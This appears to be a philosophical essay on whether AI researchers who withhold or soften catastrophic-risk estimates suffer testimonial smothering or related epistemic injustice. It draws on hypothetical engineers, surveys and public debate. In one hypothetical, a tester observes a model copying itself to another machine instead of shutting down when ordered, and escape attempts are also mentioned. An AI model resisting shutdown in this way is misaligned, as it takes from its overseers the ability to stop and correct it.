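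Festenstein has a partial answer about Nathan too. He counts an atmosphere of fear as a form of power even when nobody makes explicit threats, and says that people may exercise power without knowing it, as the students who pass the stories around might be doing. Elford's explanation is still simpler, since it doesn't require anybody on campus to have power over Nathan.

Dea discusses real students who resemble Nathan. Very conservative students were much more likely than others to say they had kept quiet for fear of a lower grade, but the political scientist Jeffrey Sachs found little sign that professors graded this way. Dea concludes that the students were not smothering their testimony, because their professors had not shown themselves incompetent to hear it. She thinks that if campaigners frightened the students with stories about biased professors, the campaigners are mostly to blame,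 and that otherwise the students were cowardly. Nathan's fear is mistaken, but he isn't a coward, because he had good evidence for it. So to judge an engineer's silence, one has to ask both whether she would in fact have suffered for speaking and what she had seen or heard.

Elford considers the objection that some silences are welcome, such as that of a racist who fears his neighbours' disapproval. He replies that such a silence can be good overall and still be partly regrettable, since it would be better if the man saw why he was wrong. The same reply applies to AI, where worriers and sceptics often think the other side's claims do harm. Colin may be glad that Ruth keeps her estimate to herself and still admit that she shouldn't have had to hide it out of fear.

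### Doubt, deference and withdrawal

Harriet, another character in Elford's discussion of Festenstein, has been told she is stupid so often that she believes she has nothing worth saying. De Gaynesford (2023), in *Who whom?*, distinguishes people who silence themselves because of other people's failings, as in Dotson's cases, from people who do so because of their own. He imagines an aid worker who has spent two years in a poor community and gives two talks about it. She speaks freely at home but says much less to the community, because she realises how often she has failed to understand what its members were telling her. Her low opinion of her competence is justified, and so is her silence. De Gaynesford adds that such opinions are often far from justified, and that the silence can then involve injustice.

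Harriet and Julius are hard to tell apart on Elford's account, since both accept someone else's judgment of what they have to say. But Julius accepts it because he knows his mentor has much more experience in philosophy, whereas Harriet accepts it only because she has heard the same insult many times. Similarly, a junior engineer has good reason to defer to a senior colleague about how a model works, but less reason to defer about whether it will kill everyone.

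Speakers sometimes keep quiet because of a difficulty in what they want to say, not because their audience silences them. De Gaynesford's other main example is a civil rights activist at a news conference who wants to say that he condemns violence but that it is sometimes justified. He realises that he would be condemning and commending violence at once, so he changes the subject. A researcher who helps to build AI systems that she considers too dangerous to build might change the subject for the same reason if a journalist asked her whether the work should stop.

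Ali's case is different, because he knew what he thought and mainly worried about his job. McWilliams (2024), in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice*, calls silences like his testimonial withdrawal. A person chooses to stay silent because she knows or reasonably expects that speaking carries a practical risk, given her unjust marginalisation, even though her hearers might understand and believe her. McWilliams argues that this still undermines her as someone who can inform others, and that philosophers should widen Fricker's and Dotson's categories to include it. The immigrant women in Warman's evidence who feared deportation may fit this category better than smothering.

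Because the definition of testimonial withdrawal refers to marginalisation, it doesn't cover everyone who keeps quiet out of fear of their employer. Employees of a company that would dismiss anyone who criticised its products have a reason to keep quiet, but they aren't obviously marginalised. If the company would dismiss only foreign employees for such criticism, the case for calling their silence testimonial withdrawal is much stronger.

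### Five questions

One can sort most silences by asking these five questions in order. The first three are about the speaker and the last two about her hearers.

1. **Does she still hold the view?** If not, she isn't withholding it. She may have changed her mind for good reasons or deferred to someone she trusts, or other people may have worn her down, as they did Hercule and Harriet.
2. **Is the cost she fears unreasonable?** If it is, and she has good grounds for her fear, her silence is non-voluntary. If she could reasonably have spoken, it is self-censorship in Elford's sense.
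3. **Does she endorse the reason for her silence?** If so, she may be showing tact, following a rule she accepts, or waiting for a better moment for tactical reasons. But if her reason exists only because others would react unreasonably, as at Micah's party, she is still under pressure. If she rejects the standard she is obeying, she is acquiescing.
4. **Does she expect her hearers to misunderstand her, disbelieve her or punish her?** Smothering requires some failure of understanding, which includes drawing false conclusions from a true report. Punishment alone points to acquiescence, testimonial withdrawal or plain coercion.
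5. **What explains the hearers' failure?** It may be predictable ignorance, as Dotson's account requires, or it may be prejudice or reasonable doubt. There may also be no failure, because the hearers secretly agree with her.

The last two questions still need asking after the second is answered, since a speaker may face both a terrible threat and an audience that couldn't follow her. The fifth is usually the hardest to answer. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, describes what Elizabeth Anderson calls "shared reality bias": people who spend a lot of time together come to see the world alike. Outsiders' claims may then make no sense to them, even though none of them is prejudiced. This could happen as easily in a team that talks constantly about catastrophe as in one that never mentions it.

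Suppose Ruth says nothing about her 10% estimate when her team plans its next model. She still believes it, and she doesn't think she ought to keep quiet. She risks only some teasing and perhaps a loss of influence, so she could reasonably speak. But the last time she raised the subject, her colleagues assumed she meant armed robots, and she expects them to assume it again and take her ordinary safety reports less seriously as a result. This may well be testimonial smothering if her colleagues have never learned the arguments and don't realise there is anything to learn, but if they know the arguments and laugh because they think them bad, she is giving in to rude disagreement.

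Inés, who works on a visa, thinks her company's next model is too dangerous to release. A foreign colleague who said so lost his job and had to leave the country, while citizens who made the same complaint were heard politely. She has good reason to fear an unreasonable penalty for speaking up, so her silence is non-voluntary. The difference in treatment makes it a good candidate for testimonial withdrawal. It isn't smothering, because her managers would understand her.

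Tomás, a doctoral student, used to put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. His supervisor, who has built AI systems for twenty years, told him this was far too high. He now says 1% and has cut the subject from his talk. If he really believes the new figure, he has deferred to her and isn't hiding anything, though her experience of building systems may not have justified so large a change.

The same questions apply to sceptics. Colin keeps his 0.1% estimate from a team that mostly fears catastrophe. He wants more testing for everyday faults, but when a previous colleague said that extinction was very unlikely, the team thought she was arguing against safety testing and moved her to other work. Colin expects them to make the same mistake about him. He could cope with being moved and sees no good reason to hide his view, so he is in much the same position as Ruth. Whether he has smothered his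 testimony depends on whether his colleagues would predictably fail to understand him, or would understand him and disagree.

Mei also thinks the danger is tiny. Her friend has just resigned from an AI company because he is terrified of what it is building, and is hardly sleeping. She listens and doesn't argue, because she thinks arguing that evening would be unkind. Nobody is pressing her to keep quiet, and she can tell him she disagrees next month, so her silence is tact. In *Self-Censorship and Associational Life in the Liberal Academy*, Chamlee-Wright (2019) traces some self-censorship among academics to a similar concern for civility, with both good and bad effects on debate. If Mei were still saying nothing a year later because her friend's circle would drop her for disagreeing, her silence would have become acquiescence.

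Anton, a doctoral student in an AI safety group, has written a paper arguing that forecasts of extinction are worthless. He doesn't submit it, because his supervisor despises people who make that argument and he expects a bad reference. He has other referees, so the reference wouldn't end his career. Because his supervisor would understand the paper perfectly, this is acquiescent self-censorship rather than smothering. If she didn't despise such people and would write a bad reference only because she had read the paper carefully and found it weak, Anton would have much less to complain about, and should probably ask her what is wrong with it.

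## Can a speculative claim be smothered?

The woman in Dotson's example who hides her husband's violence from outsiders knows that he beats her. Ruth doesn't know that AI will cause a catastrophe, and at 10% she doesn't even expect it to. One might therefore doubt that she has any testimony to smother. An argument that she does could run as follows:

1. In some settings, a catastrophic-risk claim can easily leave hearers with false beliefs that harm the speaker or others.
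2. Some hearers in those settings cannot follow the claim and do not notice that they can't.
3. They fail because of predictable ignorance, and this ignorance harms someone.
4. So a speaker who withholds the claim there smothers her testimony.

The first three steps apply Dotson's three circumstances to AI, but they don't quite establish the conclusion. Even if Ruth's colleagues would misunderstand her, she might keep quiet only because the meeting is running late. For her claim to be smothered, she has to withhold it because she expects them to misunderstand it. The argument also treats the three circumstances as sufficient for smothering, but Dotson says only that each is necessary.

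### What people hear in "10%"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took his post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, for either a blunder or calculated marketing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the employees' rhetoric "deranged". His essay makes clear that the employees fear an accident, but someone who saw only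 the title would think they had made a threat.

Other readers misread the number. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later describes a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance by September 2036 would be only about 4% by the end of 2030, so this error more than doubles the stated risk for that period. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that most non-technical people take the figure for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event.

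Axios compares such warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers would be right to be alarmed, and Hubinger evidently wanted his readers to be alarmed too, so people who took his statement as a safety alarm understood him correctly. If they made a mistake, it was to take it as a prediction that AI will kill everyone, because survival is still much more likely if the figure he gave is only a little above 10%.

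The Boeing comparison is misleading about where the number comes from. Boeing's 10% would presumably rest on tests and crash records. Inside an AI lab, as Axios explains, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. So one more safe flight should hardly change Boeing's figure, but a single surprising experiment might reasonably move Ruth's to 3% or 30%. A hearer who doesn't realise this may think she keeps changing her story.

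Mishearings like these can hurt a speaker, who will look dishonest at once if people take her for a marketer, or more foolish with every uneventful year if they take her for a prophet. But not every hostile reaction comes from a mishearing. Newport welcomes a call to boycott Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who understood Hubinger perfectly might do the same. Dotson's account covers only harm that comes through a false belief. With that limit, the first premise seems true of the general public in September 2026, though it would probably be false of a room of professional forecasters, who would ask Ruth how she got her figure.

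Hearers can also misunderstand doubts about catastrophe. P(doom) is the usual nickname for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) questions whether exchanging these estimates is a good way to start a conversation about AI, but he also says that people need to talk seriously about how to stop AI from killing everyone. A worried reader who notices only his doubts about the numbers may wrongly conclude that he sees no danger.

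### Telling rejection from incomprehension

Many people understand claims about catastrophic risk but find the evidence weak. They are competent hearers by Dotson's definition, so a speaker who withholds a claim from them has not smothered it.

There is good evidence that such people exist. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records, put it at 0.12%. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes an adversarial collaboration of this kind in which months of structured discussion brought little convergence, and concludes that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, not morals. It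 is hard to believe that people could argue for that long without understanding their opponents' claims.

The gap is partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. A person concerned about AI risk who takes "0.12% by 2100" to mean that AI will always be harmless has misunderstood these sceptics.

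Ruth can't put her colleagues through a two-month exercise, so she has to judge their understanding by what they say. The best sign is probably that a hearer can restate her claim, including the probability and the time limit, in words she would accept. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* opens with this kind of restatement. It sets out the case for existential risk step by step, starting with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be "goal-directed", before listing any weaknesses.

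Another good sign is that the hearer can say which step he rejects. Suppose Ruth reached her 10% by multiplying three estimates. She puts the chance that someone builds an AI able to overpower humanity within twenty years at 0.5, the chance that such an AI would have goals incompatible with human survival at 0.5, and the chance that nobody would then stop it at 0.4. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Colin might accept her first two estimates and put the last at 0.004, which gives his 0.1%. He would then have understood her completely, and they could argue about whether people could stop such a system. A colleague who says only "that's science fiction" may have the same objection in mind or no objection at all.

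A critic's rudeness is a poor guide to whether he understands a claim. Newport soon followed his angry essay with another, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, in which he correctly reports that the Anthropic employees fear systems too capable for people to control. He denies that scaling up language models will produce such systems, or that the models will get there by programming better versions of themselves. He also calls the people at these companies "far too weird" to act reasonably, but he clearly knows what they think. He was less accurate in the earlier essay, where he said that Hubinger was really referring to agents equipped for hacking that run for days without supervision, even though Hubinger's post mentions superintelligence by name.

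A sceptic's motives don't reliably show how much they know, either. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) contrasts intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, with politicised scepticism, which has other aims. But a lobbyist paid to dismiss the risk may know the arguments that AI is dangerous much better than an honest student does.

Some hearers understand one version of a claim and assume they have dealt with every version. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen thinks that many people find it implausible that an AI would go rogue, and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. They overlook the danger that powerful AI will make it easier for people to create dangerous technologies. Such a hearer might seem competent to a speaker who fears rogue AI but not to one who fears engineered pandemics.

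The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, sorts arguments into layers. Layer 1 contains the objections that come to mind at once, layer 2 the standard replies, layer 3 the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections were basically layer 1. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The recording was never released, and he suspects that his arguments did not interest Yudkowsky.

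However, Gowers says he knew he had thought much less about AI than about climate change. This makes him more like the philosophy student in the neuroscience class than the woman who questioned Harvin in the library. A layer-1 objection is evidence of incompetence mainly when the person making it thinks it settles the matter. This also applies to people who fear catastrophe and have never heard the standard replies to their own arguments.

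### Field's survey

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure how well AI experts know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with various terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

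One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of it. But in the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it.

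The less familiar the experts were with instrumental convergence, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. Familiarity correlated somewhat more strongly (−0.30) with the belief that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. It was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77% of the experts held.

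Field suggests that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but the correlation doesn't show which causes which. People who think the danger is tiny have little reason to read about it, so their lack of concern could equally explain their unfamiliarity. A person's job could also explain both. Safety researchers learn these terms at work, and many presumably chose the work because they were worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics, so even ten such people could account for part of the correlation. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

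Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention extinction. None of them changed participants' views significantly. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, we might expect the warnings to have had some effect. However, they took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 participants reached the questions that followed.

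*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that a longer presentation had more effect at Harvard. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI. He gave a 13-minute talk, then spent about 48 minutes on counterarguments and questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

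So hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least for an evening. But these people had chosen to attend, and their median estimate was already around 50% before Soares spoke. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with him. Before the event, those who knew more about the subject were not significantly more or less worried than the others, so the audience did not show the pattern Field found. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. They may have learned the argument in an hour, or become less likely to notice what they still didn't understand.

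Neither study measured testimonial competence. A respondent who ticks "never heard of it" has noticed a gap in his knowledge, at least of the term, whereas an incompetent hearer would miss it. People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. Although most of Field's experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. To find incompetent hearers, a researcher would have to ask people to explain the argument and say how sure they were that they had understood it, then check their explanations.

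### Ignorance and harm

One can predict fairly easily who will misunderstand a catastrophic-risk claim. Specialists in one branch of AI seldom need to study the others, and most people outside the field rarely hear probabilities for events that have never happened. But this ignorance is usually easier to correct than the situated ignorance Dotson has in mind. Gowers read the book by Soares and Yudkowsky within 24 hours, but he had put it off because he was afraid it would force him to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. Ignorance that people protect in this way can last a long time and be quite predictable. It probably fits Dotson's wording, though it seems rather different from the oppression she set out to describe.

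The premise also requires the ignorance to harm someone. If that harm is a catastrophe made more likely by people who can't understand warnings about AI, the argument assumes that the warnings are true. Nobody could then say whether Ruth's colleagues had silenced her until they knew whether she was right about AI. Citing the risk instead of the catastrophe doesn't help, because anyone who says that her colleagues' ignorance exposes everybody to a 10% chance of disaster has taken her figure for granted. Similarly, Colin can't cite the money his team will waste on needless precautions, since that assumes the precautions are needless.

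The harm has to occur whoever is right. In *A Cautionary Tale*, Dotson argues that an unwarranted restriction on someone's ability to help produce knowledge damages both that person and the state of social knowledge. If Ruth can't make herself understood, she loses a say in what her team believes. Her colleagues miss the chance to show her why her estimate is wrong if it is far too high, and they go on planning without it if it is about right. Colin's silence does the same kind of damage to his team.

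The word "unwarranted" matters because the premise would rule out very little if every silence counted as a harm. A more useful question is what the hearers would have gained by understanding the speaker, which depends on what she has to tell them.

### Knowing a probability

Definitions of testimony are less demanding than Dotson's definition of quieting, which mentions knowers and so might suggest that only people who know that what they say is true can be silenced. Jennifer Lackey's definition, which Mohamed adopts, doesn't mention knowledge. It holds that a speaker testifies if she reasonably intends to convey information through the content of what she communicates. A doctor who doesn't know whether a lump is cancer still tells her patient something when she says that it has a one-in-ten chance of being cancer.

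When Ruth says "10%", she could be telling her colleagues one or more of three things. She may be reporting what she has seen AI systems do, which she can know as well as anyone knows what happened at work. She may be reporting how confident she is, which she usually knows too, although an engineer who has to give a figure in a survey may make one up. Or she may be claiming that the evidence supports 10%, so other people should be about as confident as she is. This third claim is much harder to know. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

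Gold's complaint is essentially that people mistake a report of someone's confidence for a scientific finding. A speaker who gives only a number and her job title is partly to blame. But if she explains how she reached the number and her hearers still take it for a measurement, the failure is theirs.

Unlike Ruth, the doctor can point to many earlier patients with similar lumps. Some forecasters are trying to build a comparable record for estimates about AI. Harford explains that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, asks for predictions with an objective measure and a deadline, so that people can later check who was right. This doesn't work well for human extinction. Tetlock now works on a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people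 by 2050 at less than 5%. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about small disasters will have earned some trust about large ones, though perhaps not much, since extinction might happen in a very different way.

A speaker can therefore smother testimony about a catastrophe even if she doesn't know that the catastrophe will happen. How much her hearers lose from her silence depends on what she does know.

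### Four speakers

Priya tests models at an AI company. In 3 of 200 trials, a model copied itself to another machine instead of shutting down as she had ordered. She hasn't published this, and she leaves it out of a briefing for the sales team because they took a similar result last month to mean that the model was alive, and told a customer so. Priya knows what happened in her tests, and the sales team can't learn it from anyone else. If they would predictably misunderstand her again, this is about as clear a case of smothering as this field offers. But she has smothered only a test result, and she may know no more than Ruth does about whether such behaviour makes a catastrophe likely.

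Her colleague ran 500 trials in which the model shut down every time. He keeps quiet about them because the safety team would think he was arguing against further tests. He could be smothering his testimony in the same way.

Ruth has three estimates and her reasons for them, but no secret results. Her colleagues could check the estimates and reasons, and might learn something even if they ended up closer to Colin's figure. Her forecast is therefore worth hearing, as is Colin's, and each of them can smother their own.

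Owen has worked with language models for years and has a bad feeling about the next one, but he can't say why. He has no argument for people to misunderstand, but they might mistake his feeling for a forecast, so he could still smother it. They would usually lose little by not hearing about it. They would lose more if forty of the project's fifty engineers had the same feeling and each kept it private, because that many experienced people may well be reacting to something real.

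Lena believes every model above a certain size will try to escape from its developers. Several models have passed that size, and researchers who watched them closely saw no attempt to escape. If Lena keeps quiet because her colleagues would point this out, she is avoiding a fair objection from competent hearers. But suppose she keeps quiet when briefing executives who know neither her theory nor the evidence against it. They would laugh because they assume a computer can't try to do anything, and would then ignore her reports on other subjects. All three of Dotson's circumstances may hold here, but it seems wrong to treat Lena's silence as equivalent to Priya's.

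This suggests that the three circumstances aren't quite sufficient, and that a speaker must also have reasonable grounds for what she withholds. She need not be right, just as Fricker doesn't require a speaker to be right to deserve credibility. People could abuse this condition, since worriers and sceptics are both quick to declare the other side's theories refuted. Anyone who uses it against a speaker should be able to name the refutation and should let her answer it. Sometimes the refutation is easy to name. For example, a sceptic who keeps quiet about his theory that AI can never solve hard mathematical problems isn't smothering anything of value, because AI systems are already good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Kestin and Soares mention.

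## Can prestigious researchers be silenced in this sense?

In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, Dotson sets out to distinguish the kinds of silencing people face when they testify "from oppressed positions in society". Ruth and Colin are well paid, and most people outside their company would be impressed by their jobs. If only oppressed people can be silenced in Dotson's sense, Ruth and Colin can't be, no matter how badly their colleagues listen to them.

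The phrase doesn't clearly set such a limit. Dotson describes her three circumstances in terms of the testimony and the audience, without mentioning the speaker's place in society. She may have meant to restrict the concept to oppressed speakers, or only to say whom she was most concerned about.

### Experts on HIV

In the 1980s, public health experts told the Reagan administration that HIV was an alarming threat that required immediate action. Officials who called it "the gay disease" dismissed the warnings. Dembroff and Whitcomb (2019), in *Content-Focused Epistemic Injustice*, point out that most of the experts were heterosexual white men in government and science, so prejudice against the speakers is a very unlikely explanation. The officials rejected the warnings because they associated them with gay people. Dembroff and Whitcomb call this content-focused injustice: rejecting or pre-empting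 testimony because of prejudice about what is said, not about who says it.

They describe two forms and give a sufficient condition for each, so other cases might count as well:

- **Reactive:** a hearer rejects an assertion at least partly because of his prejudice involving its content.
- **Pre-emptive:** a hearer prevents himself or others from encountering an assertion, at least partly because of such a prejudice.

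A prejudice can "involve" the content by association, as when the officials in the HIV case linked a disease with a group they disliked, or directly, when the claim is about the group itself. Alfred Kinsey reported in 1953 that half of American women had had sex before marriage and that most of these women did not regret it. The evangelist Billy Graham called the finding about regret "lopsided and unscientific". Religious conservatives had reacted much less fiercely to Kinsey's earlier book, which contained similar data about men. The author was the same and only the subject had changed, which suggests that prejudice about women explains at least some of the anger, though Graham may simply have distrusted Kinsey's methods.

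Dembroff and Whitcomb's examples of pre-emption include Keith Thomas's lectures on women's history at Oxford in the 1950s. About half a dozen students came, while several hundred came to his lectures on Aristotle, Hobbes and Rousseau soon afterwards. Dembroff and Whitcomb assume that some students stayed away because they thought women's history unimportant, though others may have had an exam on Hobbes. People can also pre-empt testimony on others' behalf, as with a South Carolina law that bars sex education classes from discussing homosexual relationships except in connection with sexually transmitted diseases. The Reagan administration committed both forms of the injustice, since it also refused to approve money for HIV research and so kept scientists from learning more about the disease.

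In their conclusion, Dembroff and Whitcomb suggest that content-focused injustice can also occur when a speaker holds back because she sees that a hearer's prejudice would keep him from accepting her claim. They compare this to testimonial smothering. But they add that a hearer who pre-empts testimony often knows what the speaker wants to tell him, whereas smothering requires a hearer who cannot follow her and does not notice that he can't. Prejudice about a subject can make a hearer incompetent in this way, as when he stops listening as soon as it is mentioned and fills in the rest himself, but it doesn't always.

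### Whom the injustice wrongs

Dembroff and Whitcomb's conditions cover only prejudice against structurally oppressed groups, meaning groups that a society systematically and unfairly disadvantages. Claims about catastrophic risk are about everybody. Hearers who sneer at these claims may associate them with science-fiction fans or technology billionaires, while those who sneer at doubts about catastrophe may associate the doubts with industry lobbyists. None of these groups is structurally oppressed, so people who dismiss Ruth or Colin for such reasons do not meet the conditions as stated. Dembroff and Whitcomb allow that prejudice against other groups could "perhaps" produce a non-systematic kind of content-focused injustice, and that some cases might involve no prejudice at all, but they give no conditions for either.

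Dembroff and Whitcomb make this restriction because they think the injustice falls on the people whom a claim is about. They borrow Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage, in which each wire blocks only one path but the wires together trap the bird. One official who ignores one report about gay people does limited damage, but many such acts together leave a society ignorant about gay people, who then cannot deal with others on equal terms. They describe this as harm to someone "as a thing known".

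On this account, the officials wronged gay people, not the experts they ignored, so even the HIV case doesn't show that prestigious experts can be victims of content-focused injustice. If Ruth's colleagues ignore her forecast, no oppressed group becomes less well understood. It would be different if a white engineer reported that a face-recognition system often misidentified Black people, and his manager dismissed the report because he thought Black people complained too much. That would meet the reactive condition regardless of the engineer's salary.

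In *A Tale of Two Injustices*, Davis (2021) independently develops a similar account but more readily allows that the speaker is wronged. In one example, Preston, a doctor, starts telling colleagues what he has learned about fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain. James interrupts to say that these patients only want attention and that there is a reason the condition affects only women. He then changes the subject to robot-assisted joint replacement. Davis calls this content-based testimonial injustice and identifies two harms. Women and people with chronic pain lose a chance to be understood, which is part of a much wider pattern. Preston loses some of his standing as someone with something to contribute. The harm to Preston is incidental, since the prejudice won't affect him in other settings, such as when he applies for a loan, but Davis thinks he still has a just complaint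 against James.

Davis, who writes mainly about academic philosophy, says a topic can become associated with a social group through assumptions about who works on it, whose interests it serves, or how much ability it takes. The bioethicist Hilde Lindemann recalls a breakfast at which she and several male philosophers jokingly ranked the branches of philosophy by prestige. Philosophy of mind, done by "Real Men", came near the top, and bioethics, done by "stupid girls", came last. AI researchers could easily rank their own specialities the same way. Davis's account would apply directly if they put risk forecasting at the bottom because they thought of it as women's work. If their reason was instead that they despised anyone who didn't build things, they would be more like Fricker's journal referees, who were prejudiced against a research method.

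### Three readings

On a strict reading, only oppressed speakers can smother their testimony. This fits Dotson's examples and her stated aim, but it leaves open what role oppression must play. Suppose that Priya, who kept a test result from the sales team, is white, and that a Black colleague withholds the same result for the same reason. If belonging to an oppressed group is enough, only the colleague has smothered her testimony, although the sales team's ignorance has nothing to do with race. A more sensible requirement would be that oppression help explain the silence. But then neither woman has smothered her testimony, and Dotson's term cannot describe what they have in common with Harvin, whose listener was also too ignorant to see what she was missing.

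The strict reading does preserve an important difference between facing a single obstacle and being confined by a system of them. Priya faces a single obstacle. She can tell another team about her result, and the sales team's ignorance won't affect how a doctor or a police officer treats her.

An extended reading drops the requirement that the speaker be oppressed and allows that prejudice can target a claim, whoever makes it. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, provides the best support for this. Following Hume, he says that whether a hearer believes a report depends on how reliable the speaker seems and how plausible the claim would be coming from anyone. Prejudice can distort either judgment, and it may come from an ideology that isn't primarily about any group, such as the belief that under capitalism everyone gets roughly what they deserve. Someone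 who believes this will find complaints about low wages implausible, and when poor people keep making them, he may decide that the poor are lazy or envious. In the same way, a manager who is sure that new technology always turns out well might find Ruth's forecast absurd and then come to think Ruth herself is absurd. A colleague who is sure that companies always lie about danger might respond to Colin in the same way.

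A problem with the extended reading is that prejudice against a claim is hard to tell apart from reasonable doubt about it. Hume thought people were right to be very suspicious of anyone who said a dead man had come back to life, and human extinction is also an extraordinary thing to forecast. The Kinsey case suggests testing for prejudice by keeping the speaker the same and changing the topic. If Ruth's colleagues accept her estimate of the chance of a major cyberattack but laugh at an equally well-supported estimate about extinction, they are probably reacting to the topic. It is hard to show that the two estimates are equally well supported, though, because cyberattacks, unlike human extinction, have happened before.

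Another drawback is that prejudice about content may be so common that nearly everyone commits this injustice daily. Lowe accepts this but thinks most instances hardly matter. A hearer who is 60% confident in a claim when he ought to be 65% confident has not significantly wronged the speaker. The extended reading is therefore most useful for large and persistent distortions.

On an analogical reading, the mechanism is the same in AI as in Dotson's cases but the injustice is not. One can say that Priya smothered her result without implying that anyone has oppressed her. But Dotson meant the term partly as an accusation, since she calls the hearers' failure epistemic violence. Dropping the accusation may excuse some hearers too easily. A director who has laughed at Ruth's evidence for five years without looking at it has treated her unjustly, but on this reading he only resembles an unjust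 hearer.

The analogical reading still seems the best place to start, because it requires the fewest assumptions. Someone who thinks the director has treated Ruth unjustly can then argue that he is prejudiced, and someone who thinks oppression explains a speaker's silence can argue that too. Both claims need evidence beyond the fact that a speaker cut her testimony.

The speaker may not be the main victim. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, accepts David Coady's point that people can suffer an epistemic injustice by getting less than their fair share of goods such as education or expert advice. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* reports the complaint that philosophers have neglected these questions of distribution by focusing too narrowly on prejudice and oppression. If Priya's result bears on the safety of a product, her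 customers may have a stronger complaint than she does.

### Does extension empty the concept?

Philosophers who work on epistemic injustice worry about how far their vocabulary has spread. Project EPIC, which studies epistemic injustice in healthcare, warned in a 2024 post that popular concepts tend to become slogans detached from the theory behind them, as happened to Thomas Kuhn's "paradigm shifts". It may also seem morally grotesque to apply an idea drawn from the silence of women of colour to engineers who feel awkward in meetings.

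Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, helps make this objection precise. She imagines a hiring committee that turns down a white, middle-class man only because he has no Ivy League degree, although his dissertation is an important contribution to his field. She thinks he suffers an incidental epistemic injustice, but that calling it epistemic oppression would stretch the term too far and could weaken it for the people it was meant to describe. Similarly, Ruth and Colin seem to suffer at worst a local injustice from their colleagues, which it would be wrong to call oppression.

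Fricker also wants to keep her concept "bounded and specific", but mainly to exclude deliberate manipulation. In her example from *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Dickie's father misjudges Marge, and Ripley encourages him to while knowing that she is right. Similarly, if a lobbyist privately thinks Ruth's argument is good but tells journalists that she is a crank, he has not misjudged her, so he wrongs her in some other way. Fricker welcomes the extension of her ideas to patients whose doctors ignore what the patients know about their own illnesses. Even rich and eminent patients have less power than the doctor during the consultation. An engineer also has less power than her director, though unlike a patient she can get out of her situation by resigning.

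Dotson's idea can apply to well-paid people without losing its meaning, provided that one still checks all three circumstances and doesn't claim the moral seriousness of her examples. An engineer can properly use the idea to explain that she dropped a result because the sales team would have misread it, but not to claim that she now knows what Black women go through.

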